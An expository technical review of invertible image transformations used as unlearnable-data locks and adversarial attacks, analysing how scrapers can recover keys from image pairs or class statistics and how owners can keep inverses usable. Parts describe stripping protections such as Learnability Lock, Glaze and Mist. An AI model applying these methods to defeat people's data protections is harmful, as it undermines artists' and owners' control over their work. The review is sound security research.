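The rotation problem disappears if T is diagonal with positive entries, so the observer needs no pairs. Suppose a pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in clean images, and a mean of 0.509 and a standard deviation of 0.2475 in altered ones. The scale is 0.2475/0.25 = 0.99 and the shift is 0.509 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.014. No other positive scale fits these values. If the transformation has no shift, the ratio of the means gives the scale.

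Learnability Lock's linear version has this form within each class. Peng and Chen describe it as hard to reverse-engineer because it changes each image differently, but they don't test an attack that tries to recover the key. In principle, a scraper with enough clean images of the same class could recover the whole key from means and standard deviations.

In practice, the lock's scales are too close to 1 to estimate from so few images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. If the scraper has locked training images and clean test images, the ratio of their standard deviations has a sampling error of about 2%, while the scales differ from 1 by at most 1.6%. Cutting the error to 0.4% would take about 25 times as many images.

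The scraper doesn't need the scales, though, because the linear lock's effect on a class is mostly to add a fixed pattern to its images. Subtracting the clean class average from the locked class average gives an estimate of that pattern. With the same numbers of images, the error is about 2 levels out of 255 per pixel, while the pattern is up to 6 levels on mid-grey pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, so most of the error should be smooth, and the estimate should be better for fine detail. The average of thousands of clean photographs is nearly smooth, so any fine texture in the locked average probably comes from the lock, and the locked images alone might be enough to recover it.

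This might not restore accuracy. The remaining error is the same for every image in a class, so a model could still use it as a weaker shortcut.

Peng and Chen also argue that the lock's parameters are "essentially impossible to recover" from one pair. This is true of the exact parameters, which take two pairs from each class to recover. But a scraper with one pair could subtract the change seen in it from another locked image of the same class. The remaining error would be (w − 1)(x′ − x), where x and x′ are the clean pixel values of the pair and the other image. This error is at most 4 levels and usually below 1.5, while the lock itself can change a pixel by up to 8.

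The argument is stronger for their nonlinear lock, which has about 30,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 and doesn't reduce to a scale and a shift. They also tried using the linear lock on half the classes and the nonlinear one on the rest, which makes the assignment of locks to classes an extra secret. With two types of lock, an attacker has only one more yes-or-no question to answer per class.

### Unlocking with the wrong key

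Peng and Chen tested whether a leaked key endangers other locked copies of the same data. They made two separate locks of each type for CIFAR-10, unlocked images from one lock with the key to another, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. Accuracy stayed low in all four combinations:

| Key used | Images with a linear lock | Images with a nonlinear lock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key to another linear lock | 14.79% | 11.35% |
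| Key to another nonlinear lock | 19.83% | 17.81% |

The two figures for linearly locked images are identical to those for training with no defence and with random noise in the paper's data augmentation table. This may be a copying error, so the results for the nonlinear lock are safer to rely on.

The experiment suggests that an owner can give different clients different keys without one leak exposing every copy. It doesn't show that a scraper couldn't estimate the right key. A wrong key is almost bound to fail because it adds a second class-wise transformation on top of the first, and a model can learn to recognise either one. A nearly correct estimate of the key would leave a much smaller pattern, but Peng and Chen didn't test one.

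### Fewer known records than dimensions

Exact recovery of a general matrix takes D pairs, but an attacker may be satisfied with a good estimate of one record. Liu and colleagues studied this kind of attack on private records hidden by an orthogonal matrix. Their attacker knows k pairs, with k smaller than D. The attacker picks at random one of the orthogonal matrices that fit those pairs and uses its inverse to estimate a record x.

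The part of x that lies in the span of the known records comes out exactly right. The rest has the right length, d, but points in a random direction in the remaining D − k dimensions. The attack counts as a success if the error is at most a fraction ε of the record's length. Let

s = ε‖x‖ / (2d)

If s is at least 1, the attack always succeeds, because two points on a sphere of radius d are never more than 2d apart. For smaller s, Liu and colleagues gave the probability of success as (2/π) arcsin(s). This is right only when D − k is 2, and Giannella and colleagues later corrected it. For D − k of 2 or more, the probability is the share of the sphere's surface that lies close enough to the true point:

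probability = ∫₀^φ sin^(D−k−2)(θ) dθ / ∫₀^π sin^(D−k−2)(θ) dθ, where φ = 2 arcsin(s)

(The formula printed in the later paper has an exponent one higher, presumably a slip, since its probabilities would not add up to 1.)

The correction matters a great deal. Suppose the attacker accepts an error of 15% and the record's distance from the span is 30% of its length, so s = 0.25:

| Dimensions not covered (D − k) | Probability of success |
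| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 12 | 0.005% |

The 2006 formula would give 16% in every row.

Giannella and colleagues found that an attack can succeed with very few known records. On a letter-recognition dataset of 18,668 records with 16 attributes each, an attacker who knew four records was certain to succeed at a tolerance of 15% and had a more than 80% chance at 7%. These figures are for the most exposed record in the dataset, and a typical record is safer. The attacker can calculate the probability of success for every published record and choose the highest, and among thousands of similar records some lie very close to the span of the four known ones. On artificial Gaussian data with 100 dimensions, the probability for even the most exposed record stayed near zero until the attacker knew roughly 60 records, then rose sharply to one.

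Their attacker can also work out which published record belongs to which known one by looking for published records with the same lengths and the same distances from each other as the known ones. This matched nearly all the known records correctly. *Known sample attacks on relation preserving data transformations* describes an attack that relies only on which distances are larger than others. With 4 to 10 known records, it retrieved unknown ones with more than 95% precision, and added noise lowered that by only 10%.

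The attacker gets a stronger guarantee by leaving out the unknown part of the record than by picking a matrix at random. Leaving it out gives an error of exactly d, so the estimate is certain to succeed whenever d is at most ε‖x‖. A random matrix guarantees success only when d is at most half that.

### Learning to undo a protection

Pairs are easy to get when the protection tool is public. A scraper only has to find some unprotected images of the same kind, such as photographs posted before their owner began using the tool, and run them through it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BridgePure*, trained a model on pairs made this way and used it to clean other protected images.

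The model is a diffusion bridge, which produces an image in many small steps like an ordinary diffusion model but starts from the protected image instead of random noise. For each pair, training draws noisy points on paths between the clean image and the protected one, and the model learns the direction back to the clean image. To clean a new image, the model takes small steps in that direction, with the protected image as an extra input at each step. The scraper doesn't need to know how the protection works.

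Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of unlearnable data on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on clean images reached 94.01%. With 500 pairs, seven of the nine came within one point of that figure. The table includes the two that needed more:

| Protection | No cleaning | 500 pairs | 4,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimising noise | 23.79% | 93.64% | 93.87% |
| One changed pixel per image (OPS) | 13.67% | 93.31% | 93.50% |
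| REM | 20.96% | 84.34% | 93.50% |
| Noise from adversarial attacks (TAP) | 9.51% | 86.81% | 92.91% |

Results were similar on larger pictures. On photographs of 100 people's faces, 500 pairs raised accuracy from 1.7–3.2% to 82.5–87.8%, compared with 87.8% for clean images. The CIFAR figures are the best of four settings, so a scraper who couldn't check accuracy on clean images might do slightly worse.

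On CIFAR-100, cleaning the protected training set with 500 pairs helped more than adding 4,000 clean images to it. When the leak covered only some classes, five pairs per class raised accuracy on those classes above the accuracy reached with unprotected data, probably because the other classes were still protected and the network rarely mistook clean images for examples of them.

They also tested Glaze and Mist, two tools that artists use to stop image generators from copying their style. They fine-tuned a generator on 20 protected paintings by one artist, who had agreed to the experiment, and its pictures were covered in irregular patterns or blocks. The patterns disappeared when a bridge trained on only 5 or 10 other paintings cleaned the protected ones first. This evidence is weaker because it comes from looking at sample pictures in one artist's style.

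The tests included neither Learnability Lock nor CUDA. But a bridge isn't limited to added noise, and Learnability Lock's fixed scale and shift per class looks easier to learn than noise that differs from image to image. CUDA's blurs change the images much more, so the number of pairs needed to learn them is harder to predict.

### Why a few hundred pairs can be enough

An observer who knows nothing about images would need 3,072 pairs to recover a general matrix T exactly for CIFAR-10. Knowledge of what clean images look like can replace many of these pairs.

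Suppose the observer knows that both pixels in every clean two-pixel image are equal. If T is diagonal, a single altered image such as (0.66, 0.60), without its original, is enough to show that T's first factor is 1.1 times its second. The overall brightness remains unknown, because (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally plausible originals.

Real photographs follow looser rules. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, edges continue, and fine regular textures are rare on skin or sky. A model that has learned these rules can remove patterns that break them. Image models usually apply the same weights at every position, so each CIFAR pair provides about 1,000 small patches to learn from, and 500 pairs provide about half a million.

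The scraper's goal is also easier than recovering T, because a classifier trains well on images close to the originals and the scraper only has to undo T for images that occur in practice. Knowing what natural images look like helps least against changes that leave the picture equally natural, such as a slight change in brightness or contrast, which only pairs or statistics can reveal.

### Seeing only the classifier's outputs

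Some observers can submit clean images to a system that multiplies them by T, but they see only the classifier's output, not the altered images. If the classifier's first layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the output for a clean image x depends only on WTx. Two matrices T and T′ with WT = WT′ therefore give the same output for every image, and no number of queries can distinguish them.

Such matrices exist whenever W has fewer rows than columns, because some non-zero vectors v then satisfy Wv = 0. These vectors form the null space of W, and adding any of them to the columns of T leaves the output unchanged. The MNIST classifier that Zamichos and colleagues attacked had 784 inputs and 500 units in its hidden layer, so its null space has at least 284 dimensions. This observer therefore cannot recover at least 222,656 of the 614,656 numbers in T, or 36%.

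The missing numbers matter for undoing the attack. For example, with the classifier that uses only the sign of the second coordinate, the shear with rows (1, 0) and (−0.12, 1) gives exactly the same outputs as the matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (−0.12, 1). If the attacker used the shear, it changed (10, 1) to (10, −0.2). Applying the inverse of the other matrix then gives (−10, −1.4), which is still in the wrong class.

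Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, call changes in the null space "harmless perturbations". When they added such changes to CIFAR-10 images, the effect on a ResNet-50's output stayed below 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, even after they made the changes 32 times larger. Over the same range, the effect of Gaussian noise grew from 0.12 to 5.0.

Many image classifiers have no null space in their first layer. For example, 64 filters applied at every position of a CIFAR-10 image produce 65,536 outputs from 3,072 inputs. Chen and colleagues varied the spacing between filter positions, and wider spacing reduces the number of outputs. But even without a null space, some directions have very little effect. The least harmful direction they found changed the output by 0.0003 to 0.0105 over the same range of sizes. An observer would need very precise outputs to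 learn anything about T along such a direction. Later layers discard more information, since many networks replace negative values with zero, so a change to a value that stays negative has no effect.

Chen and colleagues propose using harmless perturbations to hide private images from people while a classifier continues to work on them. The perturbations didn't change the classifier's accuracy, whereas Gaussian noise lowered it by 32 points. However, they only partly hid the images. The altered images were less similar to the originals than the noisy ones were by SSIM (an average of 0.47 versus 0.68), but more similar by LPIPS, another measure of visual similarity.

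An attacker who knows W may be able to recover the original image from the hidden one, by computing Wx exactly from the hidden image and then searching for the most natural picture that fits. Infinitely many images would produce the same hidden one, and this has been given as a reason why even an attacker who knows the network can't recover the original. But most of those images don't look like photographs, so the protection may be much weaker than their number suggests.

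## Making the transformation reversible

Image owners may want to let some people undo the alteration, whereas an attacker who only wants a wrong label doesn't need an inverse. Peng and Chen have in mind photographers and artists who publish protected copies of their work and give the originals to paying users. Zamichos and colleagues suggest altering photographs to stop face recognition, so that only people with the inverse can recover the originals.

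Adding the same pattern to every image is the easiest change to undo, but anyone who has one image in both clean and altered form can recover the pattern. If each image gets a different pattern, a leaked pair exposes only that image, but the key must contain every pattern, so it is as large as the dataset. A learned matrix could serve as a smaller key that can't be recovered from a single pair.

How much data an owner saves by sending a key instead of the original images depends on the form of the matrix. CIFAR-10's training images take up about 154 megabytes. Learnability Lock's linear key for them has only 61,440 numbers, but ten full matrices, one per class, would take up 377 megabytes at 32-bit precision, which is more than the images themselves.

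### Almost every matrix has an inverse

Zamichos and colleagues require T to be invertible, but the objective they minimise has no term that enforces this. T would almost certainly have an inverse anyway, because a matrix with random continuous entries has probability 0 of having a determinant of exactly zero. In practice, how well the original image can be recovered depends on how much the inverse magnifies small errors in the stored image.

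The blur matrix that Sadasivan and colleagues use to analyse CUDA, with 1 on the diagonal and a on either side, shows how quickly this can go wrong. For a row of d pixels, its eigenvalues are

1 + 2a · cos(iπ / (d + 1)), for i = 1, 2, …, d

When a is at most 0.5, these are all positive and equal the singular values. The figures below are for one 32-pixel row of a CIFAR-10 image. Each error is a root mean square over the row, in levels out of 255, after the blurred row is rounded to whole levels and the exact inverse is applied.

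| a | Smallest singular value | Condition number | Typical error | Worst error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.502 | 3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.104 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0045 | 440 | 12 | 101 |

At a = 0.5, the worst error is 0.40 of the pixel range, and a single pixel can be off by 0.53. The worst error occurs when the rounding errors alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, because the blur shrinks that pattern most. Blurred values can also reach 1 + 2a, so an owner who halves them at a = 0.5 to fit the valid range doubles the errors. At a ≈ 0.502, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the blur has no inverse.

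Photographs contain little detail that alternates from pixel to pixel, so a matrix can nearly erase that detail without changing the photographs much. MUAT's similarity term therefore doesn't guarantee a usable inverse. Zamichos and colleagues report no condition numbers, but they restored most of the accuracy on MNIST with an inverse estimated from nearly 784 pairs. If they rounded the altered images first, this suggests that their matrix has a usable inverse, but they don't say whether they did.

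CUDA's actual filters are harder to reverse. The inverse certainly exists if the 1 is in the centre and the other eight weights add up to less than 1, but only about one filter in five has weights that small. In eight filters out of nine the 1 is off-centre, which shifts most of one edge of the picture out of the frame. Sadasivan and colleagues don't offer a way to restore the images, and assume the owner deletes the clean ones.

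Clipping can prevent exact recovery even when the transformation has a good condition number. The rotation with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) has a condition number of 1 and sends (0.4, 0.8) to (−0.16, 0.88). Clipping changes that to (0, 0.88), and the inverse returns (0.528, 0.704) instead of (0.4, 0.8). The owner can avoid this by lowering the contrast beforehand or using a file format that allows negative values.

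The only orthogonal matrices whose output never needs clipping are those that just rearrange pixels. To keep every image's pixel values between 0 and 1, a matrix must have no negative entries and no row that adds up to more than 1. The squares of the entries in each row of an orthogonal matrix add up to exactly 1, so each row must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

### Constraints that keep the inverse usable

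An attacker can restrict T during training so that its inverse stays usable. Each restriction excludes some transformations:

| Constraint | Condition number at most | Examples of what it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral norm of T − I at most L, with L below 1 | (1 + L) / (1 − L) | Reflections, rotations by 60° or more |
| Diagonal T with entries between c and C, both positive | C / c | Any mixing of pixels |
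| Near-rotation penalty at most δ, with δ below 1 | √((1 + δ) / (1 − δ)) | Making the whole image over 41% brighter |
| A lower triangular matrix times an upper one, with no zeros on either diagonal | No limit | Swapping two pixels |
| T = exp(A), the matrix exponential | e^(2‖A‖) | Reflections |
| Orthogonal T | 1 | Blurring, changes of brightness |
| Log-determinant term in the objective | No limit | Only matrices without an inverse |

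To enforce the limit on T − I, the attacker estimates its spectral norm after each training step and scales T − I down if the norm exceeds L. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) do this for the layers of a network in *Invertible Residual Networks*. They estimate the norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate can be slightly too low, so they check the exact norm after training. Staying within the limit guarantees an inverse, but some transformations that exceed it are also reversible, such as a 90-degree rotation.

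No matrix within this limit can reverse every label of a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier's score is w·x, and take w itself as the input. Its altered score is

w·(Tw) = ‖w‖² + w·(T − I)w

The last term can't be lower than −L‖w‖², so the score is at least (1 − L)‖w‖². This is positive, so the label stays the same. By the same argument, the label stays the same for every input whose cosine with w is greater than L.

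Real images may have much smaller cosines. In the earlier two-input example, the cosine was about 0.1, so a shear with a norm of 0.12 flipped both labels, and its inverse magnifies errors by at most 14%. *Bayesian view on the training of invertible residual networks* (2023) derives a related property for nonlinear transformations under the same limit. If two altered images differ by a vector v, their restored versions differ by a vector at less than 90 degrees to v, so restoring the images cannot completely reverse the direction of their difference in this case either.

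An orthogonal matrix can completely reverse a classifier's scores. If the classifier has no constant term, multiplying centred images by −1 flips the sign of every score, and multiplying by −1 again restores the images. However, the first multiplication also turns each image into a photographic negative.

The near-rotation penalty has to stay below 1, which Zhao and colleagues did not enforce.

The condition number is simplest to control when the matrix is diagonal. Learnability Lock limits its scales, which keeps the condition number at or below 1.032. Rounding still loses some information. A scale of 0.984 maps 256 pixel levels onto 252, so a few neighbouring levels merge and some pixels are one level off after unlocking.

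If the transformation is a product of triangular matrices, a user can undo it one pixel at a time without computing an inverse. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so keeping those entries away from zero guarantees that an inverse exists, but the inverse can still amplify small errors. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has a determinant of 1 but a condition number of about 102, so the attacker also has to limit the off-diagonal entries.

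The attacker can learn any square matrix A and use its exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, as the transformation, which has the inverse exp(−A). Keeping the spectral norm of A at or below 0.5 keeps the condition number of exp(A) at or below 2.72. If Aᵀ = −A, then exp(A) is a rotation, so the attacker can also use this method to learn an orthogonal matrix. The number of operations grows with D³, where D is the input dimension, and each training step takes about 480 million operations for MNIST and 21 trillion for a full STL-10 matrix.

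The last method subtracts a multiple of log |det T| from the objective. This logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of T's singular values. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, point out that such a term raises small singular values more strongly than large ones because the logarithm is steeper at small values. The term pushes a singular value of 0.01 upward 100 times as strongly as a singular value of 1.

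But a sum of logarithms can stay the same when one singular value is close to zero, if the others are slightly larger. On MNIST, raising the other 783 singular values by 1.8% each is enough to offset one of one millionth. Adding half the sum of T's squared entries to the penalty helps, because the combined penalty on each singular value is then lowest at 1.

Zamichos and colleagues make T diagonal in one variant, but they describe no limits on its entries, and they used none of the other methods. For a matrix that should change images only slightly, limiting T − I seems best, because it bounds the inverse, takes little computation to enforce and excludes mainly large changes.

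### The nonlinear version of Learnability Lock

Peng and Chen's nonlinear lock applies the same idea to a small network. For each class it computes

altered input = x + ε · tanh(h(x))

where h is a stack of five convolutional layers. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, h has about 3,000 weights per class, and this number doesn't grow with the size of the image.

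The lock has an inverse if the part it adds is a contraction, meaning that the parts added to any two images differ by less than the images do. Peng and Chen rescale every layer of h so that the layer shouldn't stretch differences. Multiplying by ε = 8/255 then shrinks the differences to at most about 3% of their size.

No formula gives the inverse, so the user recovers the original image by repeated correction, starting with the altered image as the first guess. Each step computes the change the lock would make to the current guess and subtracts it from the altered image to get the next guess. The method also works for matrices. If T has rows (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) and the altered image is (0.9, 0.6), the next guesses are (0.75, 0.375), (0.806, 0.413) and (0.797, 0.398), which approach the original (0.8, 0.4).

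Each step must subtract from the altered image, as in Peng and Chen's appendix. In their main text, each step instead subtracts from the previous guess, which would remove the change again every time. A pixel that the lock raised from 0.50 to 0.53 would then end up near 0.38 after five steps.

Each step multiplies the error by at most the contraction factor. *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 steps are usually enough for networks with larger factors. Peng and Chen use five. With a factor of 8/255, Behrmann and colleagues' 2018 error bound gives a remaining distance of at most 0.00000005 for a CIFAR-10 image after five steps.

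Peng and Chen measured an average error of 0.000491 over 500 images, thousands of times more. The layers probably stretched differences more than intended. For filters larger than 1 × 1, the common way of rescaling a layer only approximates its norm, and for a 3 × 3 filter the true norm can be up to three times the estimate. Clipping is an unlikely cause, because it would also have affected the linear lock, whose error was only 0.000000258.

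Both errors are still tiny. Rounding a CIFAR-10 image to 256 levels moves it a distance of about 0.06, so Peng and Chen evidently measured restoration before saving the images as ordinary files. For users who receive such files, rounding would matter far more than the difference between the two locks.

Unlocking also restored accuracy. A ResNet-18 reached 91.02% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 16.60% on locked ones and 91.95% on unlocked ones. But the nonlinear lock protects slightly less than the linear one. After adversarial training, a ResNet-50 reached 71.78% on images with the nonlinear lock and 65.53% on images with the linear lock.

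### Attacks built from invertible networks

Other invertible networks use coupling blocks, a nonlinear analogue of triangular matrices. A block leaves one half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. Because the first half is unchanged, the user can recompute the scale and shift and undo them.

A transformation built from reversible blocks can still fail to reverse on a computer. If every block multiplies a value by 0.1, ten blocks shrink it by a factor of ten billion, while ordinary 32-bit numbers hold only about seven digits. Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested Glow, an image generator made of such blocks and trained on CIFAR-10. It restored CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but restoration produced infinite values for 37.0% of texture photographs and for every image of random noise. A network with limits on contraction never produced infinite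 values, though its error on CIFAR-10 was larger (0.029, compared with 0.00006). An owner who tests unlocking only on images similar to the training data could therefore miss serious failures.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an image-specific attack called AdvINN from coupling blocks. It takes the clean image and a target image that carries features of the wrong class, and splits both into wavelet coefficients. Two coupling blocks then exchange information between the two sets of coefficients. AdvINN outputs the altered image and a residual image, which receives the features removed from the clean image.

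AdvINN is not a practical way to make images restorable. Reversing the network requires both of its outputs, the altered image and a residual image, and the attack fits new network weights to every image. To restore an image, a user would need the residual image and the weights, which together take up more data than the original. The attack also rounds the altered image's pixel values to whole numbers. The paper reports no test of restoration.

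On CIFAR images, AdvINN uses a single block, so it multiplies each clean wavelet coefficient by a scale and adds a shift. The scales and shifts depend only on the target image and the network weights. When those are fixed, the attack is an affine perturbation that is diagonal in the wavelet coefficients. Anyone who knows the scales and shifts can undo it without the residual image, except for errors from clipping and rounding.

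The attack's images are very close to the originals. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it always produced the chosen wrong label, with an SSIM of 0.996. Projected gradient descent succeeded in 90.2% of cases with an SSIM of 0.881, but it isn't designed to keep images similar. PerC-AL, an additive attack that minimises visible colour differences, also always succeeded and had an SSIM of 0.995, but it made larger changes to individual pixels.

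Chen and colleagues credit invertibility for the quality, because replacing the blocks with an ordinary convolutional network lowered the SSIM to 0.901. The replacement also changed the network's design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invertibility.

### Building the inverse into the model

An authorised user who only wants to classify altered images doesn't need to restore them. If the first layer multiplies its input by W, the user can replace W with WT⁻¹. The layer then computes

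WT⁻¹(Tx) = Wx

and everything after it works as before. Mohan (2026), in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, uses this identity to let a remote server run or train a model without seeing the original inputs, and recommends an orthogonal or well-conditioned matrix.

Changing a model's weights can also act as a transformation of its input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) change a layer's weights from W to W(I + αA). For the first layer, this has the same effect as multiplying the input by I + αA. They use such changes to expose a model to unfamiliar data during training without producing new images.

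Vision transformers suit this method because they cut an image into patches and multiply each patch by the same embedding matrix. A 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 values, so the key is one 768 × 768 matrix, and the model needs no other change. A convolutional first layer is less convenient because WT⁻¹ is usually no longer a convolution. On CIFAR-10, a layer of 64 filters with 1,728 weights in total could become a matrix with 201 million entries.

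*Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* (Kiya, Iijima and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to convert a transformer trained on plain images in this way, which lets the owner change the key without retraining. A later version, in *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (Kiya, Iijima and Nagamori, 2023), multiplied the patches by a random orthogonal matrix and shuffled their order. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99.03% both with and without the key. Three older ways of hiding images lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy from 91.55% to between 82.55% and 87.02%.

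Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, extended the method to object detection. They rearranged the 768 values within each image patch. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, the smallest of three models had an average precision of 51.4 out of 100 on unaltered images. This fell to 0.035 when they altered only the images, and rose back to 50.1 when they changed the model to match.

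They blame JPEG compression for the remaining gap. But the original compression affects plain and scrambled images alike, so it could explain the gap only if they saved the scrambled images as JPEG files again. Another possible cause is that the rearrangement moves values between colour channels. If the model subtracts a different average from each channel after the scrambling, it uses the wrong average for about two thirds of the values.

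### Reversibility makes secrecy harder

Anyone who recovers an invertible T can undo it, and using the same matrix on every patch makes T much easier to recover. A clean 1,024 × 1,024 image and its altered version contain 4,096 pairs of patches, and 768 independent pairs are enough to determine the matrix. If the patches are also shuffled, as Kiya and colleagues do, the attacker has to match them first. In their threat model, the attacker sees only altered images.

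Building the key into a model can also expose the key. Sueyoshi and colleagues tested publicly available models, and their key only reorders the rows of the embedding matrix. A server with the public version could match its rows to the reordered ones and recover the key. The scheme therefore needs an original model that the server doesn't have.

Mohan's scheme for running a server's own model has the same problem. A server that knows both W and WT⁻¹ can solve for T if the columns of W are independent. The scheme also shuffles and rescales the hidden units, so its secrecy depends on the server being unable to work out those changes. For remote training, Mohan compares the secret matrix to a one-time pad, but a one-time pad uses a new key for every message, while this scheme multiplies the whole training set by one matrix.

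Changing the key more often limits the damage from a leak, but it makes training on altered images harder. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (2024) notes that training on images encrypted by one client already lowers accuracy, and that independent keys for several clients would lower it further. The paper proposes a method to reduce that loss.

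A badly conditioned T makes an approximate key less useful. If a scraper's estimate of a in the blur matrix is 0.001 too low, the finest detail in the restored row comes out 2% too weak at a = 0.45 and 31% too weak at a = 0.5. But at a = 0.5, authorised users with the exact key also get poor images because of rounding, unless the owner sends them more precise files.

If the owner can send every image twice, it is better to publish the altered images and give authorised users encrypted originals. Those users then recover the originals exactly, and T doesn't need an inverse. If T has no inverse, a scraper who recovered T still couldn't compute the originals exactly, though a model trained on natural images might fill in much of what T removed.
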